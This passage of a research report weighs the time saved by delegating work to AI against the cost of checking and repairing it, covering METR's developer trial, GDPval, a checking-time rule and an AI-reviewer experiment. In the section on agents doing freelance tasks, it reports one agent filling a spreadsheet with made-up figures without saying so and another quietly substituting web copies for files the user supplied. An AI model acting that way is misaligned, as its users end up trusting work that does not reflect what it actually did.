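Several of the defects in the table are good candidates for another attempt. "Add the missing documentation" is a short request, and the result is fairly quick to check. But each of the 15 pull requests had at least three kinds of defect, so fixing one wouldn't have been enough. An agent with a list of the project's requirements could check its own work against them before a person sees it. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could resolve many of the failures in both studies.

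Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also well behind current models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models appear to speed developers up, whereas those of early 2025 slowed them down. Today's repair times may therefore be shorter than 26 and 42 minutes.

In everyday use, projects accept more of the agents' work than METR's maintainers did. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that real projects merged 65.0% of agents' pull requests to fix problems, although they closed more than half of those from one agent, Devin, without merging them. This is compatible with METR's results, because its maintainers judged a single attempt, while a real pull request can go through several rounds of correction before a project merges it. The merge rate doesn't show how much work people put into those corrections.

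### Stepping in before the draft is finished

A requester can also correct the work while an agent is still doing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents over the previous six months. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

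OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It doesn't report how long the interventions took, so the figure could include both one-line answers and an hour of debugging. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any time people spent steering agents that failed. The result shows that long tasks often still need a person's attention, but doesn't measure how much.

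Stepping in early can take much less work than repairing a finished draft. If an agent starts a six-hour analysis with last year's data, a requester who notices after ten minutes can redirect it with one sentence. If the requester notices only when the analysis is finished, every chart and conclusion will already depend on the wrong data.

But somebody has to be watching to notice. A requester who checks an eight-hour task for three minutes every half hour spends 48 minutes on it, even if the agent never needs help. OpenAI's researchers couldn't have watched everything closely. By mid-August, their agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so even a researcher who did nothing but watch could have spent only about 2.6 hours on each eight hours of agent work.

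Mistakes take less work to correct if the agent stops at points where an error would affect everything afterwards. Before running an analysis, for example, it could show the requester which data it plans to use, much as a requester could review a crowd worker's outline before paying for the sections.

### Whether a fluent draft costs more to repair

A garbled sentence in a rough translation is easy to spot, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning may read perfectly well, and the translator will notice the error only by comparing it with the original. Van Tellingen and colleagues observe that as recent translation systems make fewer obvious mistakes, the mistakes that remain are harder to find on average.

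Fluent errors can also be harder to correct once the editor has found them. If a report's conclusion is wrong, the model has probably written the preceding pages to lead up to it, so changing the final sentence won't be enough. A polished draft may also look closer to finished than it is, so a requester could keep editing when rewriting it would be quicker.

The correction times from Castaldo and colleagues offer some support for this. GPT-3.5's drafts needed slightly fewer edits than GPT-4's but took nearly twice as long to correct, which the researchers suggest may have been because the edits were more complex. But they didn't show that GPT-3.5's drafts were more fluent, so the result is better evidence that the number of edits is a poor measure of correction time.

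In most cases, though, better drafts do seem to take less work. GPT-4's drafts were the fastest to edit, and in earlier research, the poorer machine translations saved less time. METR estimated that code which passed its tests took 16 minutes less to repair than the average for all the code.

A fluent draft may take longer to correct per error than a rough one but less time overall, because it may contain fewer errors. For example, a rough draft with 20 obvious mistakes that take a minute each needs 20 minutes of repair, while a fluent draft with three subtle mistakes that take five minutes each needs 15. The fluent draft would take longer if each of its mistakes took more than about seven minutes to find and correct.

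An editor who finds only two of the three subtle mistakes will finish in 10 minutes and may think the draft was better than it was.

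## How much checking is worth its cost

Lijo offers a rule for when to stop looking for mistakes in a draft, since an editor who has found two doesn't know whether there is a third. The rule is based on how often drafts are defective, how long a defect takes to find, and how much trouble a missed defect causes later.

The rule starts from a detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a defect within V minutes of checking if there is one to find:

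s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a defect (not Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between checkers). If κ is 5 minutes, the checker has a 63% chance of finding the defect within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. The curve comes from search theory and describes a steady search with no clue to where the target is. B. O. Koopman used it in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

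### When to stop

After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains a defect the checker hasn't found is q·exp(−V/κ), where q is the draft error rate. If there is such a defect, the chance of finding it in the next minute is about 1/κ. Finding it saves c − R minutes, because the requester pays for the repair (R) and avoids the later cost (c). So another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as:

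q·exp(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ > 1

Before any checking, V is zero, and the condition becomes q > κ/(c − R). The right-hand side is the break-even error rate, which Lijo writes as q†. If the AI system's drafts are defective less often than this, checking them costs more than it saves. If they are defective more often, the best checking time is:

V = κ·ln(q/q†)

In Lijo's worked example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, while missing it wastes 600 minutes (ten hours). The break-even error rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the rule to several error rates.

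| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Defects found | Drafts released with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

At an error rate of 30%, releasing every draft unread would take an average of 180 minutes per draft later on. Following the rule takes about 26 minutes per draft, including the time for checking, repairs and the few defects that still get through.

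### Why better drafts save time but let through as many errors

The share of drafts released with a defect stays at 0.85% as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, because the checker always stops once the chance of a remaining defect has fallen to 0.85%. A better draft starts closer to that level, so the improvement only shortens the check.

Cutting the error rate from 30% to 3%, or from 10% to 1%, saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. Going from 1% to 0.1% saves less than a minute, because drafts with a 1% error rate already get very little checking. A better AI system leads to fewer errors in the finished work only below 0.85%, where checking stops altogether.

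When the error rate is above break-even, a requester who wants fewer escaped defects can make drafts easier to check, for example by asking for links to sources or running a test suite. If this cuts κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the break-even rate halves to 0.42%, and the share of drafts released with a defect also halves. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking was barely worthwhile before and now finds defects faster.

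The calculation treats q and κ as separate, but the errors that a better system leaves may be harder to find, as in translation. If a new AI system makes half as many errors, 5% instead of 10%, but they take twice as long to find, the break-even rate doubles to 1.7%. A checker who follows the rule exactly then spends 10.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and releases twice as many defective drafts.

### Showing that checking can stop

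A requester can't look up q for their own kind of task, so they have to estimate it from audited drafts. If the true error rate were 0.85%, the break-even rate, the chance of k audited drafts all being clean would be (1 − 0.0085)^k. This falls below 5% at 352 drafts, so the requester needs 352 clean audits in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below break-even. The number needed is roughly three divided by the break-even rate. If one audit finds a defect, the total rises to about 560.

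At 20 minutes each, 352 audits take 117 hours. Skipping a six-minute check on each later draft would save that much time after nearly 1,200 drafts. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices could reasonably do that many audits. Someone who commissions one report a week would need almost seven years to complete them, and by then would probably be using a different AI system.

The audits also have to count defects in drafts before anyone repairs them. In *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, Azevedo (2026) gives the example of an AI system that is right two times in three and a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work will think the AI is 35% more accurate than it is, and may decide the AI no longer needs the reviewer.

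### What the rule assumes

The constant escape rate depends on five assumptions:

- A draft has at most one defect that matters.
- The detection curve keeps the same shape however long the checker looks.
- Repairs don't leave or add defects.
- The checker knows the error rate and treats the later cost as their own.
- The checker decides in advance how long to read, and doesn't stop on finding a defect.

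Lijo tests what happens without some of these assumptions. If defects become easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of q, and the escape rate changes as the AI improves. If the checker stops at the first defect, a better AI system lets slightly more errors through. The escape rate rises from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective to 0.84% when 2% are.

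The curve also never reaches 100%, which is wrong for a short document that someone can check completely. In a brief with nine figures, a careful checker who compares all nine with the filings should find any that are wrong.

Checking is harder to justify for long reports. At six minutes per claim, a report with 200 claims takes 20 hours to check, and a checker who goes through them in no particular order would need about ten hours on average to find a single wrong one. If missing that error would add ten hours of work later, the break-even error rate is 600/590, which is more than 100%, so looking for the error wouldn't be worth the time even if the requester knew it was there. Checking is easier to justify if the report has several errors, because the checker would probably find one sooner. It is also easier to justify if the error would add more work later. At 100 hours, the break-even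 rate drops to 10%. But the requester can change the result most easily by first checking the claims that a decision depends on, because errors in those claims would add more work later and take less time to find.

### What over-trust costs

Over-trust means underestimating how often drafts are defective. A checker who thinks the error rate is 3% when it is 30% will spend 6.3 minutes on each draft instead of 17.8. Under the assumptions above, 8.5% of drafts then go out with a defect instead of 0.85%.

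The checker also makes fewer repairs, and so appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. But the additional escaped defects add about 46 minutes, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. In general, someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking loses κ(m − 1 − ln m).

Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A tenfold overestimate wastes only 7 minutes per draft, all of it on unnecessary checking. A requester who is unsure how reliable an AI system is should therefore lean towards underestimating its reliability. This holds, at least in direction, for detection curves of any shape. Lijo proves that over-trust never makes a checker slower and never reduces escaped defects.

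### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the briefs on three companies, each with nine figures. The figures came from quarterly filings published after the reviewer's training, and some briefs contained one deliberately planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

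In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 defective drafts went out with a wrong figure, which is 22.5% of all the briefs. At the stated time values, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused a later loss of 135 minutes.

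A warning hardly helped. In another 40 reviews, the reviewer also had instructions to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing. It missed errors because it didn't look, since it corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one.

The amount of checking did not follow the logarithmic rule. When given the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, at 5% it checked every figure about half the time, and from 10% upwards it always did. It apparently weighed only a full check against no check, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

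The experiment tested one AI model and no people, so it can't show how a tired analyst would behave. The instructions stated the costs, which few real checkers know, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Lijo works alone and used Claude to help write the code, run the experiment and draft the paper. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but didn't record them in an outside registry. The result is good evidence that a misleading error rate can stop this model from checking, and a reason to test other reviewers.

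The experiment also produced an example of too much checking. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, the reviewer had no information about the drafter's record, so it checked every figure in 20 briefs and corrected nothing. Together the two models cost 2.2 times as much as Sonnet writing the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. If the 140 briefs count as independent audits, which is generous because they came from only 20 sets of filings, the drafter's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. The review wasn't worth doing because that is less than the break-even rate of 4.5%.

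### The price at which faster work stops paying

The later cost of a defect is the hardest number in the rule to know. Lijo therefore suggests calculating how high it would have to be to cancel the time saved. This is the break-even defect cost:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / additional share of tasks with an escaped defect

If an AI system saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, it breaks even when each extra defect loses the requester 18/0.03 = 600 minutes. A requester should therefore use the system only if they expect a defect to lose them less than ten hours. If the system saves time without adding defects, they can use it without doing this calculation.

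Calculating how much checking is worthwhile requires a study that measured both time and errors. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues) is one such study. It appeared in a journal in 2026 but used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. About half of the 758 participants, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group, worked on inventing and marketing a shoe, a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did it well. Those with AI finished in 61 to 65 minutes, compared with 84 for those without it, and got higher marks, so there was no loss of quality to weigh against the time saved.

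The other half solved a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had designed the problem so that consultants would have to guide GPT-4 to the right answer.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

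Using AI on this problem was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to put right, which is only ten minutes more than an unaided consultant took to solve the whole problem. A client who acts on a wrong recommendation will probably lose far more than that. Among the published results Lijo re-examines, which include GDPval and METR's study of developers, this is the only trade-off between speed and quality for which the published figures give such a break-even point.

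The introduction to prompting didn't improve the trade-off between time and accuracy. Compared with consultants who had only GPT-4, those who also got the videos and documents saved another 4.7 minutes but were wrong 10.6 percentage points more often, or 44 minutes saved per additional wrong answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that this group was wrong most often but scored highest for coherence, averaging 7.3, against 6.9 with GPT-4 alone and 5.9 without AI. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would therefore have preferred this group's answers.

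Over-trust could explain why the consultants checked so little, but they might also have known GPT-4's error rate and not much minded being wrong in an experiment. Their performance could affect their bonuses, but no client was going to use the answers. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling some participants the error rate or by changing the stakes.

### When the worker and the employer want different amounts of checking

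The rule assumes that the person checking cares about all the time later lost to a mistake. An analyst whose mistake loses the firm 600 minutes may personally lose only 60 of them. With κ and R as before, the analyst's break-even error rate is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, while the firm's is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are defective, the analyst has no reason to check, but the firm would want 12.3 minutes of checking on each draft.

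*Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. The worker's and employer's interests conflict because the employer cares more about whether the result is right and less about the worker's effort.

In the paper's illustrative example, a worker can do better by delegating to AI without checking, even though the employer does worse. The worker gains 8 points from a correct result and loses 6 from an incorrect one, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose the worker is very bad at spotting AI errors, and doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1.5 points. Working by hand then earns the worker an average of 3.0 points, and delegating without checking earns 3.1, so the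 worker delegates. The employer's average result falls from 7.05 points to 4.9.

The worker in this example is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI, and would have done the task by hand if it had taken 1.3 points of effort instead of 1.5. The employer would therefore see quality drop suddenly when workers cross that threshold, rather than decline gradually with some warning.

A better AI system can lead a worker to stop working by hand, which can leave the employer worse off. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same worker would keep working by hand and the employer's result would stay at 7.05 points. Improving the AI to 65% lowers that result by more than two points, and it doesn't recover until the AI is right about 73% of the time. With the same formulas, a worker who is good at spotting errors, and whose best level of checking catches 72% of the AI's errors, raises the employer's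 result to about 9.5 points.

One remedy in the paper is to pay workers for checking, which shrinks the region of unchecked delegation. The model assumes the employer can observe how hard someone checks. In practice, an employer may see that an analyst opened the filings and spent ten minutes on them, but not whether the analyst compared the figures. A more direct test would be to plant occasional errors and count how often people find them.

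The model itself hasn't been properly tested. The paper applies it to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician fully matched the experts' findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, and took about a third less time with AI. Work with AI was again faster and less accurate, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the paper presents the exercise only as a way to fit the model to data.

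### Choosing which cases to review

A requester with many similar drafts can also check some more than others, as Argonaut did with its menus. The saving depends on how well the requester can tell good drafts from bad ones in advance. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan, and state how confident they were. The researchers then looked for the cheapest rule for choosing which answers to send to a clinician so that overall accuracy would reach 76%, and tested it on cases they had set aside.

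GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach the target, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, which is 96 fewer per 1,000 cases. The likely reason is that the available signals were better at identifying Sonnet 5's wrong answers. A requester who compared only the accuracy scores would not have seen this difference.

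Both shares look high for such a small improvement. Azevedo gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that a reviewer has to see:

share to review = (target accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (share of outputs that are wrong × share of errors the reviewer corrects)

If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 13% of Sonnet 5's answers would be enough on average. The published figures presumably allow for clinicians' mistakes and chance variation in the test. The formula can also be used to identify targets that review can't reach. If an AI system is right 55% of the time and reviewers correct half of the errors they see, reaching 80% accuracy would mean reviewing 111% of its work.

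### Where to put a few reviews in a long task

A requester who delegates a single long task has to choose when to review it. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models an AI agent that writes a document in stages while a person reviews it a fixed number of times. In this model, the agent's idea of what the person wants is never exact. It gets closer with each review, then drifts further off with every stage the agent completes alone. Each review also takes longer than the one before, because the person reads everything written so far.

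If reading took no time, it would be best to space reviews almost evenly, to stop the agent from drifting too far at any point. Because reading does take time, it is better to move reviews towards the beginning, when there is less to read. Luo and Ding prove that under their assumptions the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on. If reading takes long enough, all the reviews should come at the very start.

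The study tested six review schedules on two ten-stage tasks: writing the related-work section of a research paper (40 papers) and building a web page (10 pages). Scores are out of 10. The second column counts the sections the reviewer read, including rereads.

| Reviews after sections | Sections read | Related-work score | Web-page score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
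| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 14 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24 | 5.1 | 6.6 |

Three reviews were much better than none, whatever their timing. Waiting until section 7 was a poor choice because it required the most reading and produced no better text and a worse web page than most of the alternatives. The case for widening the gaps between reviews, rather than keeping them even, is weaker. The evenly spaced schedule scored within 0.2 points of the best on both tasks, well within the margin of error, though on web pages it required 50% more reading than the best schedule.

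Language models acted as both reviewer and judge in the two tests, with no human participants, and in the related-work test the same model did both jobs. The reviewer was given the actual section from the published paper, so it had a more detailed target than most requesters have at the start of a project. Someone who works out what they want by reading drafts may get less from a review after the first section.

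The advice also depends on how people reread. If software shows the requester only what has changed since the last review, later reviews take little longer than early ones, and it becomes better to space reviews evenly. However, the model leaves out errors that spread, such as an analysis built on last year's data, and these are a strong reason to review early.

A requester who is responsible for the result will usually also want to see the finished work, so Luo and Ding suggest placing the last review at the end. For a ten-section report with three reviews, that could mean reviewing the work after sections 1, 4 and 10. The requester would read 15 sections in all, counting rereading, the same as with reviews after sections 2, 5 and 8, but no section would go out unread.

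## Whether time is saved once review is counted

In 2025 OpenAI announced that frontier AI models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure describes how quickly a model produces a draft. Lijo compares it with OpenAI's own paper, which gives an estimated speedup for GPT-5 of between 1.12 and 1.39 times when an expert has to review each draft and redo the ones that fail.

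### From 90 times faster to 1.12

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and an expert's response, such as a document or spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled versions of the work, one by the expert and the others by AI.

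Experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete each of these 220 tasks. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, which makes it about 90 times faster before grading is counted. Grading took 109 minutes, and graders rated GPT-5's draft better than the expert's 39% of the time.

Patwardhan's team then modelled an expert who asks for a draft, reviews it, keeps it if it is good enough and otherwise does the whole task by hand. If w is the share of drafts the expert accepts, the average time is:

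T = L + V + (1 − w)·H

This is the general sum for delegated work with some simple values filled in. Waiting (L) takes 4.5 minutes and checking (V) takes 109. The draft error rate (q) is 1 − w, or 61%, and repair takes as long as the unaided task (H). The check finds every bad draft, and specifying and integration take no time. For GPT-5:

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes per task, or 11%, which makes the work 1.12 times as fast. Even if GPT-5 produced its drafts instantly, the work would be only 1.14 times as fast.

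The expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one passes. The average time is then (L + V)/w, or 113.5/0.39 = 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster than working alone. The expert reads 2.6 drafts on average and spends about 280 of the 291 minutes reviewing them.

| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Speed before review | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
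|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o wrote the fastest, but it was the only one of the four models that made the expert slower. Trying it repeatedly was worse than trying it once, because the expert would have to review eight drafts on average to get a good one.

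Delegation breaks even when T equals H, which happens when:

w = (L + V)/H = 113.5/404 = 28%

Below this acceptance rate, the expert saves time by writing everything by hand. Above it, each extra percentage point saves about four minutes. The threshold is the same for one attempt as for repeated attempts.

Review also limits the speedup. If every draft passed, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, so the work could be at most 3.6 times faster. A perfect model that answered instantly would raise that limit only to 3.7 times, unless the expert reviewed faster or skipped some of the review.

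### How much the assumptions matter

Lijo points out that a failed draft could need anything from a trivial fix to a complete redo, so the published figures are consistent with a speedup anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56 times for one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues provide some evidence of where in this range the answer lies. They asked other experts to rate GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% were bad or catastrophic. By a rough calculation, a requester who redid only the bad or catastrophic drafts would redo about 18% of all drafts, and the work would be 2.2 times faster. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether the requester wants something usable or something at least as good as an expert would have written.

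The assumption that review catches every mistake inflates the saving more. About 3% of the losing drafts, or roughly 2% of all drafts, were catastrophic, with something like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If the expert missed half of these and each missed draft took more than about 80 hours to deal with later, the 44-minute saving would disappear. This calculation leaves out mistakes in the experts' own work, and GDPval didn't measure the defects that remained in that work or in reviewed drafts.

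The 109 minutes may also be a poor estimate of checking time. Graders read at least two versions of each piece of work, which a requester wouldn't need to do. But they only had to decide which was better, while a requester is responsible for what the draft contains. Specialists in the fact-checking studies needed six to 17 minutes per claim, so they could check between six and 18 claims in 109 minutes.

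The unaided time is also uncertain, because the experts reported it themselves. Reviewers checked their figures, but the paper gives two different averages for the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes in its speed analysis and 9.49 hours (569 minutes) in its summary. Using the longer time, one attempt with GPT-5 makes the expert 1.24 times faster.

The formula for repeated attempts can greatly underestimate the time needed if some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose GPT-5 passes 70% of the time on half of the tasks and 8% of the time on the other half, for the same 39% average. An expert who keeps trying until a draft is acceptable would need 162 minutes for an easy task and 1,419 for a hard one. The average is 790 minutes, almost twice as long as working by hand. In practice the expert would give up on the hard tasks. Better instructions could also raise the chance of success after a failure,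 which Patwardhan and colleagues mention as a reason their figures may underrate the models.

These figures also leave out the time needed to review the expert's own work. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece the expert produced, including those redone after rejecting a draft, the speedup from one attempt would rise from 1.12 to 1.20 times.

### The missing time for instructions

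Professionals wrote the GDPval requests in advance, and the calculation leaves out the time this took. With GPT-5 and one attempt, a requester can spend up to 44 minutes on instructions before the whole saving is gone. That may be enough for a familiar kind of report, but perhaps not for a task whose relevant facts are scattered across old emails and several people's memories.

Shorter instructions take less time to write, but they can make the drafts worse. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier set of tasks, so its scores can't be used directly in the formula. But each percentage-point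 drop in the acceptance rate adds four minutes, so a requester who saves 20 minutes on instructions loses time overall if the rate falls by more than five points.

An instruction that works for every task is a better use of time, because somebody has to write it only once. The team wrote one that told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them, and to check its work against the request. Together with some technical improvements, this raised GPT-5's success rate by five percentage points, which would save about 20 minutes per task.

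In GDPval, the models' success rates were highest on tasks that took an expert under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Delegating longer tasks can save more writing time, but the requester also has to reject more drafts.

### A newer model in the same formula

The models in the table are from 2024 and 2025. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran five newer or open models on the same 220 tasks to compare the value of their work with the energy they used. GLM 5.2 produced the most valuable work of the five. Adding up its results for each occupation shows that it beat or tied with the unaided expert on 128 tasks, or 58%. Its average time was 22.7 minutes. With GDPval's times for unaided work and review, the formula gives:

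T = 22.7 + 109 + 0.42 × 404 = 301 minutes

Using the model is 1.34 times faster than working by hand, or 1.45 times faster if the expert does something else while the model works. Repeated attempts would make it about 1.8 times faster.

This result is calculated from two different studies, and nobody timed an expert working this way. The 58% counts ties as successes and comes from an AI judge, whose verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. All the models tested had publicly available weights, so the leading commercial models might do better. But a higher acceptance rate can't raise the result above 3.7, the limit set by 109 minutes of review.

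### Experts who had an AI system to work with

Timing people directly avoids most of these assumptions. Zeinali and colleagues had records of experts doing the 220 tasks with AI and other experts doing them without it. The assisted experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. Their recorded time included preparing the request, waiting, monitoring, reviewing and correcting, so it measures nearly all of T.

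The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average. Their work may also have been better, since GLM 5.2 matched it only about half as often as it matched unaided experts' work. An AI judge made those comparisons too, and it may have favored features of AI-assisted writing that a client wouldn't care about.

The 23% saving is very uncertain. The published 95% interval, for the tasks on which GLM 5.2 matched the assisted expert, runs from 46% less time to 5% more. Different people also worked in the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from one group being quicker. The saving also depends on which tasks are counted. On the larger set of tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the unaided expert, the published dollar values imply that assisted experts used about 48% less time, with hours weighted by wages.

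GDPval's original figures may also overstate how long the tasks take by hand. The newer unaided times for the same tasks have a median of 2.34 hours, compared with 5 hours in GDPval. If a task takes 140 minutes and its draft still needs 109 minutes of review, delegation can save at most 22% of the time, even when every draft is perfect. This limit is rough, because shorter tasks presumably need shorter reviews, and the 109 minutes is an average while the 140 is a median. Still, an expert who overestimates how long a task would take by hand will overestimate the time saved by delegating it.

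On the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted experts, it took 84% less time than they did. The judge identified those tasks by comparing finished work from both sides. A firm with only GLM 5.2's draft would have to review it to find out whether the task was one of them, so replacing the experts on those tasks wouldn't necessarily save the full 84%.

### Agents that finish early

In another comparison, agents had a similar lead over people before anyone checked their work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI agents with three freelancers per task on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On the tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. The two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a freelancer.

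However, agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures would have taken a careful check to find, because the requester would have seen a complete document in the right format. One agent couldn't read figures from scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up ones without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for other copies.

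Fairly ordinary amounts of checking and repair could remove most of the 88% saving. At that rate, a task that takes a person 100 minutes takes an agent about 12. If review takes 27% of the unaided time, as in GDPval, a successful draft takes 39 minutes in all and the saving falls to 61%. If a third of drafts also fail and a person redoes them, the average rises to 72 minutes and the saving falls to 28%. The numbers for review and failure are assumptions.

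Some of the freelancers chose to use AI tools. Those who used them for single steps, such as getting ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower and spent much of their time reviewing and debugging.

About a quarter of the 48 human work sessions involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps, so that contrast relies on roughly three sessions in which someone delegated everything. Wang and colleagues also note that people who delegated everything may have known less about the task, in which case they might have been slow anyway. The result is a reasonable hint about what can go wrong, but so few self-selected sessions can't show that delegating whole tasks is slower in general.

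The researchers also tried dividing one data-analysis task between a person and an agent. The agent had previously failed because it couldn't find the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and the task took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. But this division required knowing where the agent got stuck, which the researchers had learned from its earlier failure.

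### METR's developer trial

The best-known randomised test of net time savings is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers through METR, which later studied whether maintainers would merge AI-written code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

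Developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39% longer). The times included changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code, so they covered checking and repair as well as writing.

The researchers labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% reviewing or cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some of the rest writing prompts. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, given the 19% slowdown, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Those 16 minutes are less than the 19 added, so they couldn't explain the whole slowdown even if AI had saved no writing time. Developers were also idle for a larger share of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions,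 so they wrote prompts and waited for many results they didn't use.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew things about them that were not written down. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

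Lijo reanalysed the public data and reproduced the 19% increase. But that figure is an average of proportional changes, so a short task counts as much as a long one. A manager who pays for hours would want the change in total hours instead. Total hours were 24% higher with AI after adjusting for the slightly longer tasks that the AI group received by chance, and 34% higher without that adjustment. The 24% figure is higher than the 19% mainly because times varied more with AI, so unusually slow tasks added more to the total.

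The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than the headline result suggests. Lijo used a method designed for small numbers of workers and got an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which just includes no effect. The trial could reliably detect an effect of about 25%, but it would have needed about 1,350 tasks to detect one of 10%.

AI may have sped up some tasks even though it slowed developers down on average. Developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Developers might therefore save time by using AI only on the tasks where it helps, but the trial doesn't show how to recognise those tasks in advance.

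### The follow-up and the tasks it missed

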